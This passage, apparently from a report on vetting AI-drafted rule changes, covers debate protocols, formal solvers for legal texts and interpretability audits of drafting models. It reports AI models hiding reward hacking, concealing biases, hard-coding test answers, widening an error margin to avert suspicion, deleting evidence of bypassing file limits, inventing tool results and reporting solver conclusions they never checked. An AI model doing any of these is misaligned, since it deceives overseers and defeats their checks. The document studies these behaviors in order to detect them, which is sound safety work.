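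The defender of a 200-clause draft could make this kind of argument by claiming that each of its 1.3 million groups of three clauses is safe. If one group is harmful, a judge who checks a thousand at random has a less than 0.1 percent chance of finding it. A critic might have good reason to distrust the draft, perhaps because the drafter's earlier amendments turned out badly, and still be unable to name the harmful group. If the rules of debate require the critic to find it, a dishonest defender wins, but requiring the defender to dispel every suspicion would let a dishonest critic block any complicated amendment.

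### Letting the critic express doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different role for the critic. The defender, called the prover, divides its claim into a few smaller ones, and the critic, called the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then challenges the estimate for one claim as too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns points in proportion to the size of the error. They repeat these steps with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

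Suppose the prover divides a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each part a 25 percent chance of being false. The prover has no reliable way to pick out a bad estimate, so it can expect to gain very little by continuing. The estimator can therefore maintain that the whole claim is false without finding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over many questions, an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's score low with computing effort comparable to the prover's. This result requires each claim to have few parts, because each additional part multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by more than eight. An honest prover is sure of winning only if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is stable.

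Stability means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug say it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 version corrects.

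Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to hold for legal arguments that weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence. An argument about what a legislature meant by a word might qualify. A claim that a draft contains no trap is different, because a single harmful combination makes it false. If someone divides that claim into four parts, all four must be true, so doubts about them add up and ρ is 4 at every step.

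The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters divide the claim. With ρ at 4 and ten divisions, that is about one in four million. The estimator would need computing proportional to the square of four million to hold a dishonest prover below that score. Checking every piece would take less computing, because ten divisions produce only about a million pieces.

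When an honest prover has no stable argument, the method can reject a true claim. This is safer than accepting a false one, but it could leave ratifiers unable to approve a complicated amendment that was sound. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average, so a system could perform well over a hundred drafts and still fail on the only one with a hidden clause.

Ratifiers could instead ask for a draft that is easier to defend. Suppose the amendment on delegates also said, "No rule imposes a material cost on a person unless that person, or a delegate whom that person chose, has agreed to it." Whether silent residents were safe would then depend mainly on that sentence, on how other rules defined its terms, and on whether any clause overrode it. A critic would have far fewer places to search, and the defender's whole argument could be short enough for a person to check.

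## Turning the draft into a formal model and testing it

An overriding sentence that protects silent residents gives a critic fewer places to search, but someone still has to check whether any clause in the draft defeats it. A computer can help if people first translate the draft into a formal model, which is logic or code that the computer can use to work out what the rules require.

The translator writes each clause as a statement about facts that are either true or false. The ratifiers, or someone acting for them, state a property that must always hold. A program called a solver then looks for a combination of facts that obeys the rules but breaks the property. If it finds one, someone restates the case in ordinary words so that the ratifiers can decide whether it is a real problem.

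### The delegate clauses in code

The three invented clauses on delegates can be modeled in a few lines. A, B and C are each true when the clause with that letter is in force. The other names describe a resident to whom a company has offered standard terms that impose a material cost.

```
default_delegate = B and year >= 5 and not chose_delegate
has_delegate     = chose_delegate or default_delegate
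directed         = instructed or (C and default_delegate and not objected)
consent          = said_yes or (A and has_delegate and directed)
bears_cost       = consent

Property: if bears_cost, then said_yes or instructed
```

"Instructed" means the resident told a delegate to accept. The line for "bears_cost" comes from the existing rule that a cost requires consent. The property holds if nobody bears a cost without having done something to accept it.

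For a resident who does nothing, the model gives these results.

| Clauses in force | Default delegate, year 6 | Delegate directed to accept, year 6 | Bears the cost, year 6 | Bears the cost, year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | No |
| A | No | No | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | No | No |
| C | No | No | No | No |
| A and B | Yes | No | No | No |
| A and C | No | No | No | No |
| B and C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
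| A, B and C | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | No |

The model has eight yes-or-no inputs: the three clauses, whether year five has arrived, and four facts about the resident. The property fails in exactly one of the 256 possible cases. In that case, year five has arrived, all three clauses are in force, and a resident who has not chosen a delegate, given an instruction, said yes or objected still bears the cost. If clause A covered only delegates whom people had chosen, the property would hold in all 256 cases.

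A real draft would have far more inputs. Thirty yes-or-no facts produce about a billion cases, so solvers rule out large groups of cases at once instead of listing them. This often works well, but some problems are still too hard.

The solver also checks the whole draft at once, so reviewers don't have to guess how many clauses combine to cause the harm. A drafter who spread the effect over four clauses to escape a search that tests three at a time would gain nothing, as long as the translation included all four. Testing subsets is useful afterward to find out which clauses to change.

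### Gaps and contradictions

Almost any body of rules should have certain properties, so people can test for them without suspecting a particular harm. For example, the rules should give an answer in every case they cover and should never give conflicting answers in the same case.

*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes a tool that searches for both problems in laws written in Catala. *Catala* (2021) introduced this programming language for laws that state a general rule and then add exceptions. Suppose income tax is 20 percent, but 10 percent for households earning no more than $10,000 and 15 percent for households with three or more children. Both exceptions apply to a household with three children and an income of $9,000, and no rule determines which rate applies.

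CUTECat runs the code on one set of facts and records the conditions that determined the result. It then reverses one of those conditions, uses a solver to find facts that fit the new set of conditions, and runs the code again. It repeats this until it has followed every possible path through the code or run out of time. For the French housing benefits code, which is nearly 20,000 lines long including the legal text, it generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of computing time.

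A search like this would probably have found that Estonia's tax act made online casino games taxable but set no rate for them, if someone had encoded both relevant clauses. It would not flag the clauses on delegates, because they produce exactly one result for every resident. Detecting the effect of those clauses requires checking the model against a property about consent.

### A tax scheme as a plan

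Fratrič and colleagues searched for loopholes by treating them as plans, sequences of permitted steps that lead to a result the law was not meant to allow. Their prototype identified the tax avoidance scheme known as the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich".

They wrote their model in a small language based on Prolog, a logic programming language. The model describes a group of companies using six kinds of fact, including where each company is based, where its managers are, and which intellectual property it owns or rents. Three actions change those facts: adding a subsidiary, licensing intellectual property and transferring it. Each action includes a reference to the law that permits it, because its effect can depend on the jurisdiction. In the European tradition, for instance, a company is located where it operates, while the British tradition gives more weight to where it is managed.

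In the case study, an American parent company owns a technology patent. Its group can earn $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. A company that licenses the patent to another can charge 90 percent of the licensee's revenue, which moves profit between countries. The program builds structures step by step. At first it favors those close to the starting point, and it gradually gives more weight to profit after tax and setup costs.

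Plans in the most profitable group used each of the two Dutch tax provisions behind the scheme about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times in the other groups. They also used the British rule on company residence more often, but Fratrič and colleagues thought this was hardly enough to identify the Irish half of the scheme.

They therefore had a second program learn rules that distinguished the highly profitable structures from the rest. About 83 percent of the structures these rules flagged were highly profitable, and the rules apparently caught about two-thirds of the highly profitable ones. (The paper labels the 67 percent figure "specificity" and gives 99.4 percent for sensitivity, but its other figures fit only if the labels are swapped.) A diagram of the strongest rules showed the core of the scheme, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to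 a Dutch company that licensed it to others.

A search for plans requires only a measure of what somebody might want, not a list of forbidden results. For the rules on AI agents, the program could take a company that wants to fly drones at night and search for the cheapest permitted way for it to get every resident's consent. One plan would be to wait until year five, send terms to the default delegates, and wait 30 more days.

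### Two readings of one tax rule

Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, compared using a formal model with asking a language model directly. They used section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people exclude from taxable income some of the gain from selling their main home. The limit is $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a couple who both meet certain conditions, including living in the home for two of the past five years.

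People who sell early for a reason such as a new job get a reduced limit. For couples, the law reduces one of two limits, "whichever is applicable", but does not specify which applies when only one spouse meets the conditions. The tax scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified this problem.

In the test case, the husband qualifies fully and the wife has lived in the home for 12 of the required 24 months. Adding their individual limits gives $250,000 plus $125,000, or $375,000. Reducing the joint limit by half gives $250,000, although the paper elsewhere describes this reading as giving the full $500,000. Federal regulations now require adding the individual limits, so the inconsistency remains only in the statute.

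GPT-4o found the problem with only one of the researchers' three prompts, the one that quoted the words "whichever is applicable". It missed the problem when they asked for any inconsistencies and when they hinted that two rules gave different outcomes. Adding a Prolog version of the section to the prompts did not change the score, but on the successful prompt GPT-4o then used only two of the three relevant provisions instead of all three.

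Running the Prolog code separately did not solve the problem at first, because GPT-4o had encoded only the reading that adds the spouses' limits. With GPT-5's help, the researchers compared the code with Lawsky's formal model and found three more errors. The code ignored two of the three time periods that determine the reduction, reduced the limit for people who had met the full two-year requirement, and let one spouse's history satisfy both spouses' conditions.

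The corrected program varied how long ago one spouse had last used the exclusion, from 1 to 36 months. The two readings gave different answers at every value below 24 months and the same answer from 24 months on. At one month, the couple could exclude $260,417 under one reading and $20,833 under the other.

Yadamsuren and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate for Prolog and 33 percent for GPT-4o, but the comparison is unfair. The researchers knew where the inconsistency was and had coded both readings into Prolog, while GPT-4o got one attempt at each prompt. GPT-4o was also much weaker than the models of late 2026. The study shows that code can identify exactly where two known readings diverge, which is useful to a legislature deciding whether to fix the wording. It offers little evidence that the method finds readings nobody has thought of.

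Even the map depended on how the program combined the spouses' time periods, which the statute also leaves open. The readings conflicted when the program took the shorter or the longer period, but agreed when it took the average.

### Newer models as translators

Translation has improved since then. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code. GPT-6 got 38 percent of test returns exactly right by calculating them directly and 95 percent by first translating the forms into a program. After the researchers used other returns with known answers to find and repair faulty lines, the program got every test return right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 52.5 percent right with direct translation and 85 percent after the same repairs, so the result depends heavily on the model.

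Tax forms are easier to translate than most statutes because they are written for ordinary taxpayers and gather each year's changes in one place. More importantly, nobody has completed returns under a law that has not passed, so somebody would have to write the expected answers for a draft amendment. A person who has missed an effect of the amendment will write the wrong answers or leave out the case where the effect appears. Han and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on a finite set of returns does not prove that a program is right for every taxpayer.

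Bae (2026) warns in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that checking a translation against the translator's own understanding can also make it look better than it is. Bae instead compared code with Korean companies' disclosures of whether they were legally small or medium-sized. New size limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision outside the main text let existing small and medium-sized companies keep their status until March 31, 2018. Code without that provision matched 83 to 86 percent of the disclosures, and adding it raised the figure to 89 to 90 percent. A translator who worked only from the main text would have missed this deferred effect, even though it was stated openly elsewhere.

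### Official use of rules as code

Governments already write rules as code, often to calculate what people owe or to help them comply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice to New Zealand's Better Rules program in 2018. Denmark has required new laws to be "digital-ready" since the same year, and New South Wales built a compliance tool from a coded version of its 2020 community gaming regulation.

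France has tried Catala with its family benefits fund and its tax administration. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) calls both projects proofs of concept. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the tax administration was also moving its working income tax system to Mlang, a different tool derived from its existing code. Goutagny and colleagues say their tool could make it possible to use such methods during legislation, but they do not present this as established practice.

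### Effects that the translation loses

Even a perfectly reliable solver can give the wrong answer about a law, because it tests only the law's translation into a formal model. If J. Crew's lenders had commissioned such a model of their loan agreement, the translator would probably have encoded "proceeds" as cash, and the solver would have reported that the trademarks were safe.

Language models make changes of this kind without being asked. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) examined translations of one article of the EU's data protection law and found simplifications and additions that altered the scope of important terms. Even the short model of the delegate clauses settles a question that the text leaves open. If a resident tells a default delegate to accept and later objects, the code gives the instruction priority over the objection.

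The danger is greater if the drafter also supplies the model. A dishonest drafter could encode clause C as requiring a reply, and the property would then pass every test. Ratifiers should get the model from someone else who works from the final text.

Ratifiers also need to run the solver themselves. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, asked five language models to translate contract clauses into logic and run a solver on them. All five sometimes skipped the solver and reported conclusions that it did not support. This could raise their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0 percent of the time when it reported a result itself, but 74.5 percent when the researchers ran its translations through the solver. A model can reach the right answer by relying on an assumption it never wrote into the logic, which leaves ratifiers with no proof to inspect.

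Some assumptions are hard to avoid. Wang and colleagues relabeled 400 examples from confidentiality agreements and found 71 in which a conclusion that earlier annotators had accepted did not strictly follow from the text. For example, an agreement may require the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This does not strictly limit the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure.

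Open terms such as "reasonable" and "material" cause a different problem. A translator can leave such a word as an input, so that the solver considers both possible answers. The solver might then report that a silent resident bears the burden of night flights if the noise counts as material, and ratifiers can see that the outcome depends on whoever decides that. But with many open terms, the solver will also report cases that depend on absurd judgments, such as one minute being reasonable notice. Replacing "reasonable" with "48 hours" would remove those cases but also change the rule.

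Bae gives an example from German rules on minimum volumes of hospital treatment, under which an exception depends on whether there are "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of below-threshold sites that were still entitled to provide treatment rose from 34 to 64 percent. A model that encoded only the threshold could not have captured that change.

### Independent translations

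Ratifiers can ask two or more translators to turn the draft into formal models separately, then use a solver to find every case on which the models disagree. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, did this with nine language models and ten provisions of EU law. About half of the 304 pairs of translations that overlapped enough to compare disagreed on at least one case. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine, then turned selected disagreements into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

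One story tested whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. The system was prohibited under four translations and not prohibited under the other four, depending on how they interpreted an exception for law enforcement. Legal commentators also disagree about the wording of that exception. Another story revealed a clear error: one model had required two conditions for a contract term to count as not individually negotiated, when either was enough.

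Comparing translations does not reveal errors that all the translators share. In the contract example, two models both treated one way of meeting the legal test as the only way, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. The same would happen if every translator read "proceeds" as cash. Bae cites research on Australia's copyright law in which legally trained people also produced different code unless they first agreed on key terms. Agreeing beforehand would save work, but it could remove the disagreement that would expose a trap.

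This can take considerable work. Vernie and Grabmair's method produced 148 representative disagreements for ten provisions. At that rate, a 200-clause draft would produce nearly 3,000. That estimate is probably high, because two translators would disagree less often than the study's nine, and the researchers chose complex provisions.

Translating the code back into words is a check that takes less work. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes a version in which a solver compares the original logic with logic made from the back-translation, but it calls checking meaning an open challenge. A misreading in the original logic would pass if it carried through to both the back-translation and the new logic. People might catch it by comparing the draft and the back-translation side by side, since "cash proceeds" would stand out next to a clause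 that has only "proceeds".

### Properties that nobody thought to state

If a solver finds no violation, this rules out only the harms that somebody described. If the property for the delegate clauses had said that nobody may bear a burden without consent, it would have held in every case, because the clauses count silence as consent. Ratifiers could invite the public to submit properties, but people who don't yet know that a change will affect them would have little reason to do so.

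Vernie and Grabmair suggest applying their method to a law before and after an amendment, which would show unintended changes without requiring anyone to name a harm. In the model of the delegate clauses, a resident can be in 32 situations, counting those before and after year five separately. Adding all three clauses changes the outcome in seven of them. The resident has instructed a delegate to accept in six of those seven and has done nothing in the other.

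A large amendment would change far more outcomes, and most of the changes would be intended. Software could group similar changes, but a drafter could still hope that a bad case ended up in a group that looked harmless. The solver's output also doesn't show how many people are in each situation. Only one of the seven situations involves a silent resident, but that one might describe most of the public.

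### Ratifying the code with the text

If ratifiers approved the code as binding law, AI agents could run exactly what people had tested, and no later translation could change it. But few people are fluent in both law and logic. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also identifies this shortage as the bottleneck in writing law as code. Most ratifiers would therefore be approving a text even harder to read than the original, and a mistake in the code would become law.

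Ratifiers could instead approve both the ordinary text and the code, and say that the text prevails if the two conflict. The code would then resemble a statement of effects. If the text imposed a burden that the code had ruled out, a panel could suspend that effect until ratifiers voted on it. This would protect people who relied on the published tests, but agents would need to know what to do while the panel was deciding.

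Ratifiers could also give legal force to the property being tested, which is short enough for everyone to read. If "nobody bears a material cost without having done something to accept it" overrode the other clauses, a way to cause harm that was missed in translating the draft into a formal model would still be unlawful when someone found it. But a rule this broad would also stop an emergency drone carrying medicine from flying over a street where people are asleep. Ratifiers would have to write exceptions, and those would need the same tests as the rest of the draft.

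## Interpretability audits of the AI that wrote the draft

An AI system that drafts a rule change may contain information about a harm that ratifiers never thought to test for. In an interpretability audit, people examine the system's internal computations as well as the text it wrote. Nobody could examine the human drafters of earlier laws this way.

Reading a clause can show people what it does, while an interpretability audit examines what the model represented when it wrote the clause. Clause C of the invented amendment on delegates would have the same wording whether the model represented it as a way to spare delegates routine work or as a way to bind people who ignore notices. If an audit found signs of a plan to bind people, lawyers would have a specific harm to check for. An audit might also help distinguish errors from clauses that came from instructions or training, which is rarely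 possible from the text alone.

### From activations to words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a series of layers. After each layer, the model's state at that token is a long list of numbers called an activation. Activations carry information about the text so far and what may come next, but people cannot read them directly.

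A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into simpler patterns, called features. Researchers collect many activations and train the autoencoder to rebuild each one by combining a few features from a large dictionary. A person or another model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and names it, for example "concealment".

The name researchers give a feature can be wrong, because the feature may track something that merely tends to accompany concealment. A stronger check is to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A Texas feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a California feature, the model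 answered "Sacramento".

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds each NLA from two altered copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes four or five short snippets about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation's numbers from the snippets alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

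The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E/V, where E is the average squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones, and V is the average squared distance between the originals and their mean. A reconstructor that always outputs the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behavior. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a line in its instructions indicating that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the NLA descriptions. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state.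 The model then gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behavior varied with small details of the prompt.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a secret into a model and another tries to find it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Its training data described an invented research paper listing 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them.

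*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Ratifiers will rarely have a drafter's training data, so they will usually be in the same position as the team that failed.

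Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the task to AI investigators. Some of those that had an NLA and could talk to the model, but had no access to training data, discovered that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

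The NLA mainly helped investigators explain odd behaviors they had already seen and did not significantly increase how many they found. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward-model flaws that connected them.

AuditBench tests more kinds of hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each of 14 behaviors to four models, varying how they taught the behavior and how they trained the model not to confess. An AI investigator audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. An audit counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

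Investigators succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best method raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the model. It used a second AI system to write many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text.

Interpretability tools raised investigators' success rate from about 40 to 47 percent on the easiest group of models. On models trained more strongly not to confess, investigators did nearly 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

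One of the hidden behaviors, expressing skepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific legislation, was close to what ratifiers of AI rules might fear. In one version, investigators found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, which had shown features about AI governance and criticism of government. They found it in 14 of 16 using activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 of 16 using each of two methods that relied only on prompts and outputs.

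Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. No interpretability tool helped find this favoritism. Investigators usually found it by having the model write what a user might say, because the model kept inventing users from Anthropic. Ratifiers who suspect that a drafter favors one company should therefore thoroughly test its outputs as well as examine its activations.

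Investigators also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A lawyer shown features about "notice" and "deadlines" could similarly fail to ask what happens to a resident who does nothing.

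### What models represented but did not report

NLAs can also detect beliefs that a model appears to hold but does not state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a task as a test. They took NLA descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. For comparison, they found such references in 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing tests.

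The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. When the researchers made the prompts for 11 evaluations more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them. Šekrst and Geld object that the internal state might track artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested, since rewriting the prompts would affect both. Either way, a drafter that ratifiers test on practice amendments might behave differently on a real one.

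Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports cases closer to a concealed provision. In less than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognize as disallowed and then tried to hide them. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It found no clear cover-ups by the final version. Anthropic notes that the rate may be higher in other settings.

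In one episode, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without disclosing how it got it, and widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious.

No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the search was an accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features related to avoiding suspicion became active while the model chose the margin of error. A similar audit of an AI drafter might show whether it represented a clause's effect while writing the clause or only discovered the effect later and did not disclose it.

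In another episode, the model got around a limit on which files it could edit and then removed the evidence. In a written comment, it gave the plausible explanation that the cleanup would keep later file comparisons tidy, but the internal description was "cleanup to avoid detection". A heading such as "Minor corrections" could similarly disguise a concealed provision.

These are a few selected episodes, and the model's written reasoning had already revealed part of the deception about the database. In a small experiment, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for deception not visible in the output. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions included phrases such as "mock license records". But the results varied so much between training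 runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of their method.

### A proposed audit of the drafter

Nobody appears to have published a test of these methods on legal drafting. The following procedure is a proposal.

Ratifiers would require the sponsor to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions, any documents it used and every intermediate draft. An auditor could then run the saved text through the saved model and recalculate its activations, so nobody would need to store them while the model was drafting.

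The auditor would next ask a fresh copy of the model what each clause changes, for whom and when. An NLA or sparse autoencoder would provide evidence of what the model represented while writing each clause. The auditor would compare the copy's answers with this evidence and send any mismatch to human lawyers.

| | Internal evidence of an effect | No internal evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|
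| The model reports the effect when asked | Lawyers confirm it and add it to the statement of effects | The model may have worked it out only when asked, but lawyers still check it |
| The model does not report the effect | Lawyers examine the clause first | The effect may not exist, or the model may not have foreseen it |

When asked about clause C, the model might answer that the clause saves delegates from weighing routine offers. Suppose NLA descriptions at several points in the clause mention people who ignore notices and end up bound. A lawyer who followed this up would read clauses A, B and C together and find that silent residents count as consenting.

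The lawyer could check the draft's text for the effect without having to decide whether the NLA had described the model correctly. A false description would waste some of the lawyer's time, but a true one could identify a property that nobody had thought to have the solver check.

Reading every activation would take a lot of compute, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. A draft with 200 clauses of 130 tokens each has 26,000 tokens, which would produce 13 million tokens of description. Sampling ten tokens per clause would reduce this to one million, still far more than a lawyer could read, so another AI system would have to sort the descriptions first.

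Sampling can also miss the tokens where the model represents an effect. Ten random samples from a clause have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one such token if the model represents the effect at a third of the tokens, but only about an 8 percent chance if it does so at a single token. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA measure detected it, apparently because most of the samples came from other parts of long responses.

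Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging helped with invented results until the stretch became longer than the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to recover, because signs of the word appeared mostly at the start of the model's response.

### Descriptions that mislead

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. One wrongly described a passage on Korean historical records as naming a particular source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about themes than specifics, and that claims appearing at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Errors about specifics are a serious weakness in legal work, where the difference between "may" and "shall" can matter more than the theme. An auditor could reasonably treat repeated references to silence as a lead, but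 should not rely on a description to establish who is bound or when.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims about the text by rewarding accuracy in a short final phase of training. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They could check those claims against the text, but an auditor has no such record of the drafting AI's aims.

Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. An NLA might output, "Delegates, silence and a 30-day deadline; the drafter wants to reduce paperwork." The words before the semicolon may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the reconstruction might be about as good if the rest read "the drafter wants residents not to notice".

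The experiment on odd and even numbers partly answers this, since changing a description changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that such changes matter but argue that the changes do not show whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or something else. For a rule change, their objection applies mostly to claims about intent. A lawyer can confirm a clause's effect without knowing whether the model intended it, but an NLA description alone is not enough evidence to call the clause deliberate.

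A higher reconstruction score does not always make an NLA better for auditing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users still treat the score as the main test of an NLA. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every auditing measure improved early in training, but some later declined while the score kept rising.

Features can also be misleading. One related to concealment may be active because the text is about concealment, even if the model is concealing nothing, and it would presumably be active often while a model drafted a law against fraud. In one Mythos Preview episode, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active when the model emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them, although this was a valid way to complete the task.

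As with AI reviewers, false alarms could far outnumber true detections. Anthropic's monitoring flagged a transcript if a feature's strongest activation was in the top 1 percent of a reference set. If one draft in 100,000 involved concealment, that threshold would flag about 1,000 drafts that didn't for each one that did. Anthropic used Claude to group the flagged transcripts and remove uninteresting cases before people reviewed them. An audit of drafts would need a similar filter, which could mistakenly remove a draft that involved concealment.

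Ratifiers should not treat a clean audit as proof that a draft is safe. A model may represent something in a form that an NLA cannot put into words, and some models may have aims that the available tools cannot detect.

### Planted secrets and ordinary behavior

Auditing games use secrets that researchers trained into a model, and these may be easier to find than preferences that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A preference learned from millions of existing laws might leave more diffuse traces.

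*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested the tools on behavior that nobody had planted. In one case, 26 of Gemma-3-27B's 30 answers misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers made the mistake, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

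The researchers collected many such cases and asked other AI systems to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behavior. Their predictions were no more accurate with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The tools often described both the relevant words and the resulting behavior, but not how they were connected. NLA outputs explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6 percent of the changes that affected behavior.

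This is evidence against using an NLA to decide why a drafter included a clause. It is weaker evidence against using one to find an effect, because lawyers need only a lead that they can check in the text.

Auditors can also use the study's method and rerun the drafter with one thing changed. They could request 30 drafts for a committee with a month to read and 30 for a committee that votes the same day. Suppose 27 of the first 30 explanatory notes include the fact that silence counts as acceptance, and 9 of the other 30 do. That is a difference of 60 percentage points, and Karvonen and colleagues counted a difference of 50 points as a real influence.

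Such a result would show that the drafter discloses less when it expects hurried readers, and showing this would not require interpreting its activations. It would not prove that the drafter wanted to hide the effect, since it might have written shorter notes to suit busy readers. The comparison could also fail if the drafter treated both requests as tests, and NLA descriptions might help reveal whether it did.

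### Unforeseen effects and other authors

If nobody foresaw an effect, an audit will find no sign of intent. If an AI system had written J. Crew's loan agreement and represented "proceeds" only as cash, an audit would have found nothing about trademarks. An audit would also find no intent behind an effect that depends on an older rule the drafter did not consider. As audits get better at identifying deliberate concealment, it becomes more important to keep looking for accidental effects by other means.

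A rule change may also have several authors, as Estonia's gambling law apparently did. If a person edited a model's draft, an auditor could not learn that person's reasons from the model's internal states during drafting. The auditor could run the edited text through the model, but would learn only how the model represented the words when reading them. The sponsor would therefore have to record who made each change.

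Ratifiers need independent auditors as well as good records. Examining a model's activations requires access to the model itself, and for many commercial systems only the developer can grant it. Anthropic's staff or research fellows took part in most of the experiments described here, many of which used the company's own models. If ratifiers suspect that a developer has shaped a drafter to favor the developer's interests, they cannot rely on that developer to run the audit. They could require the sponsor to use a model that outside auditors can inspect, even if it is less capable.
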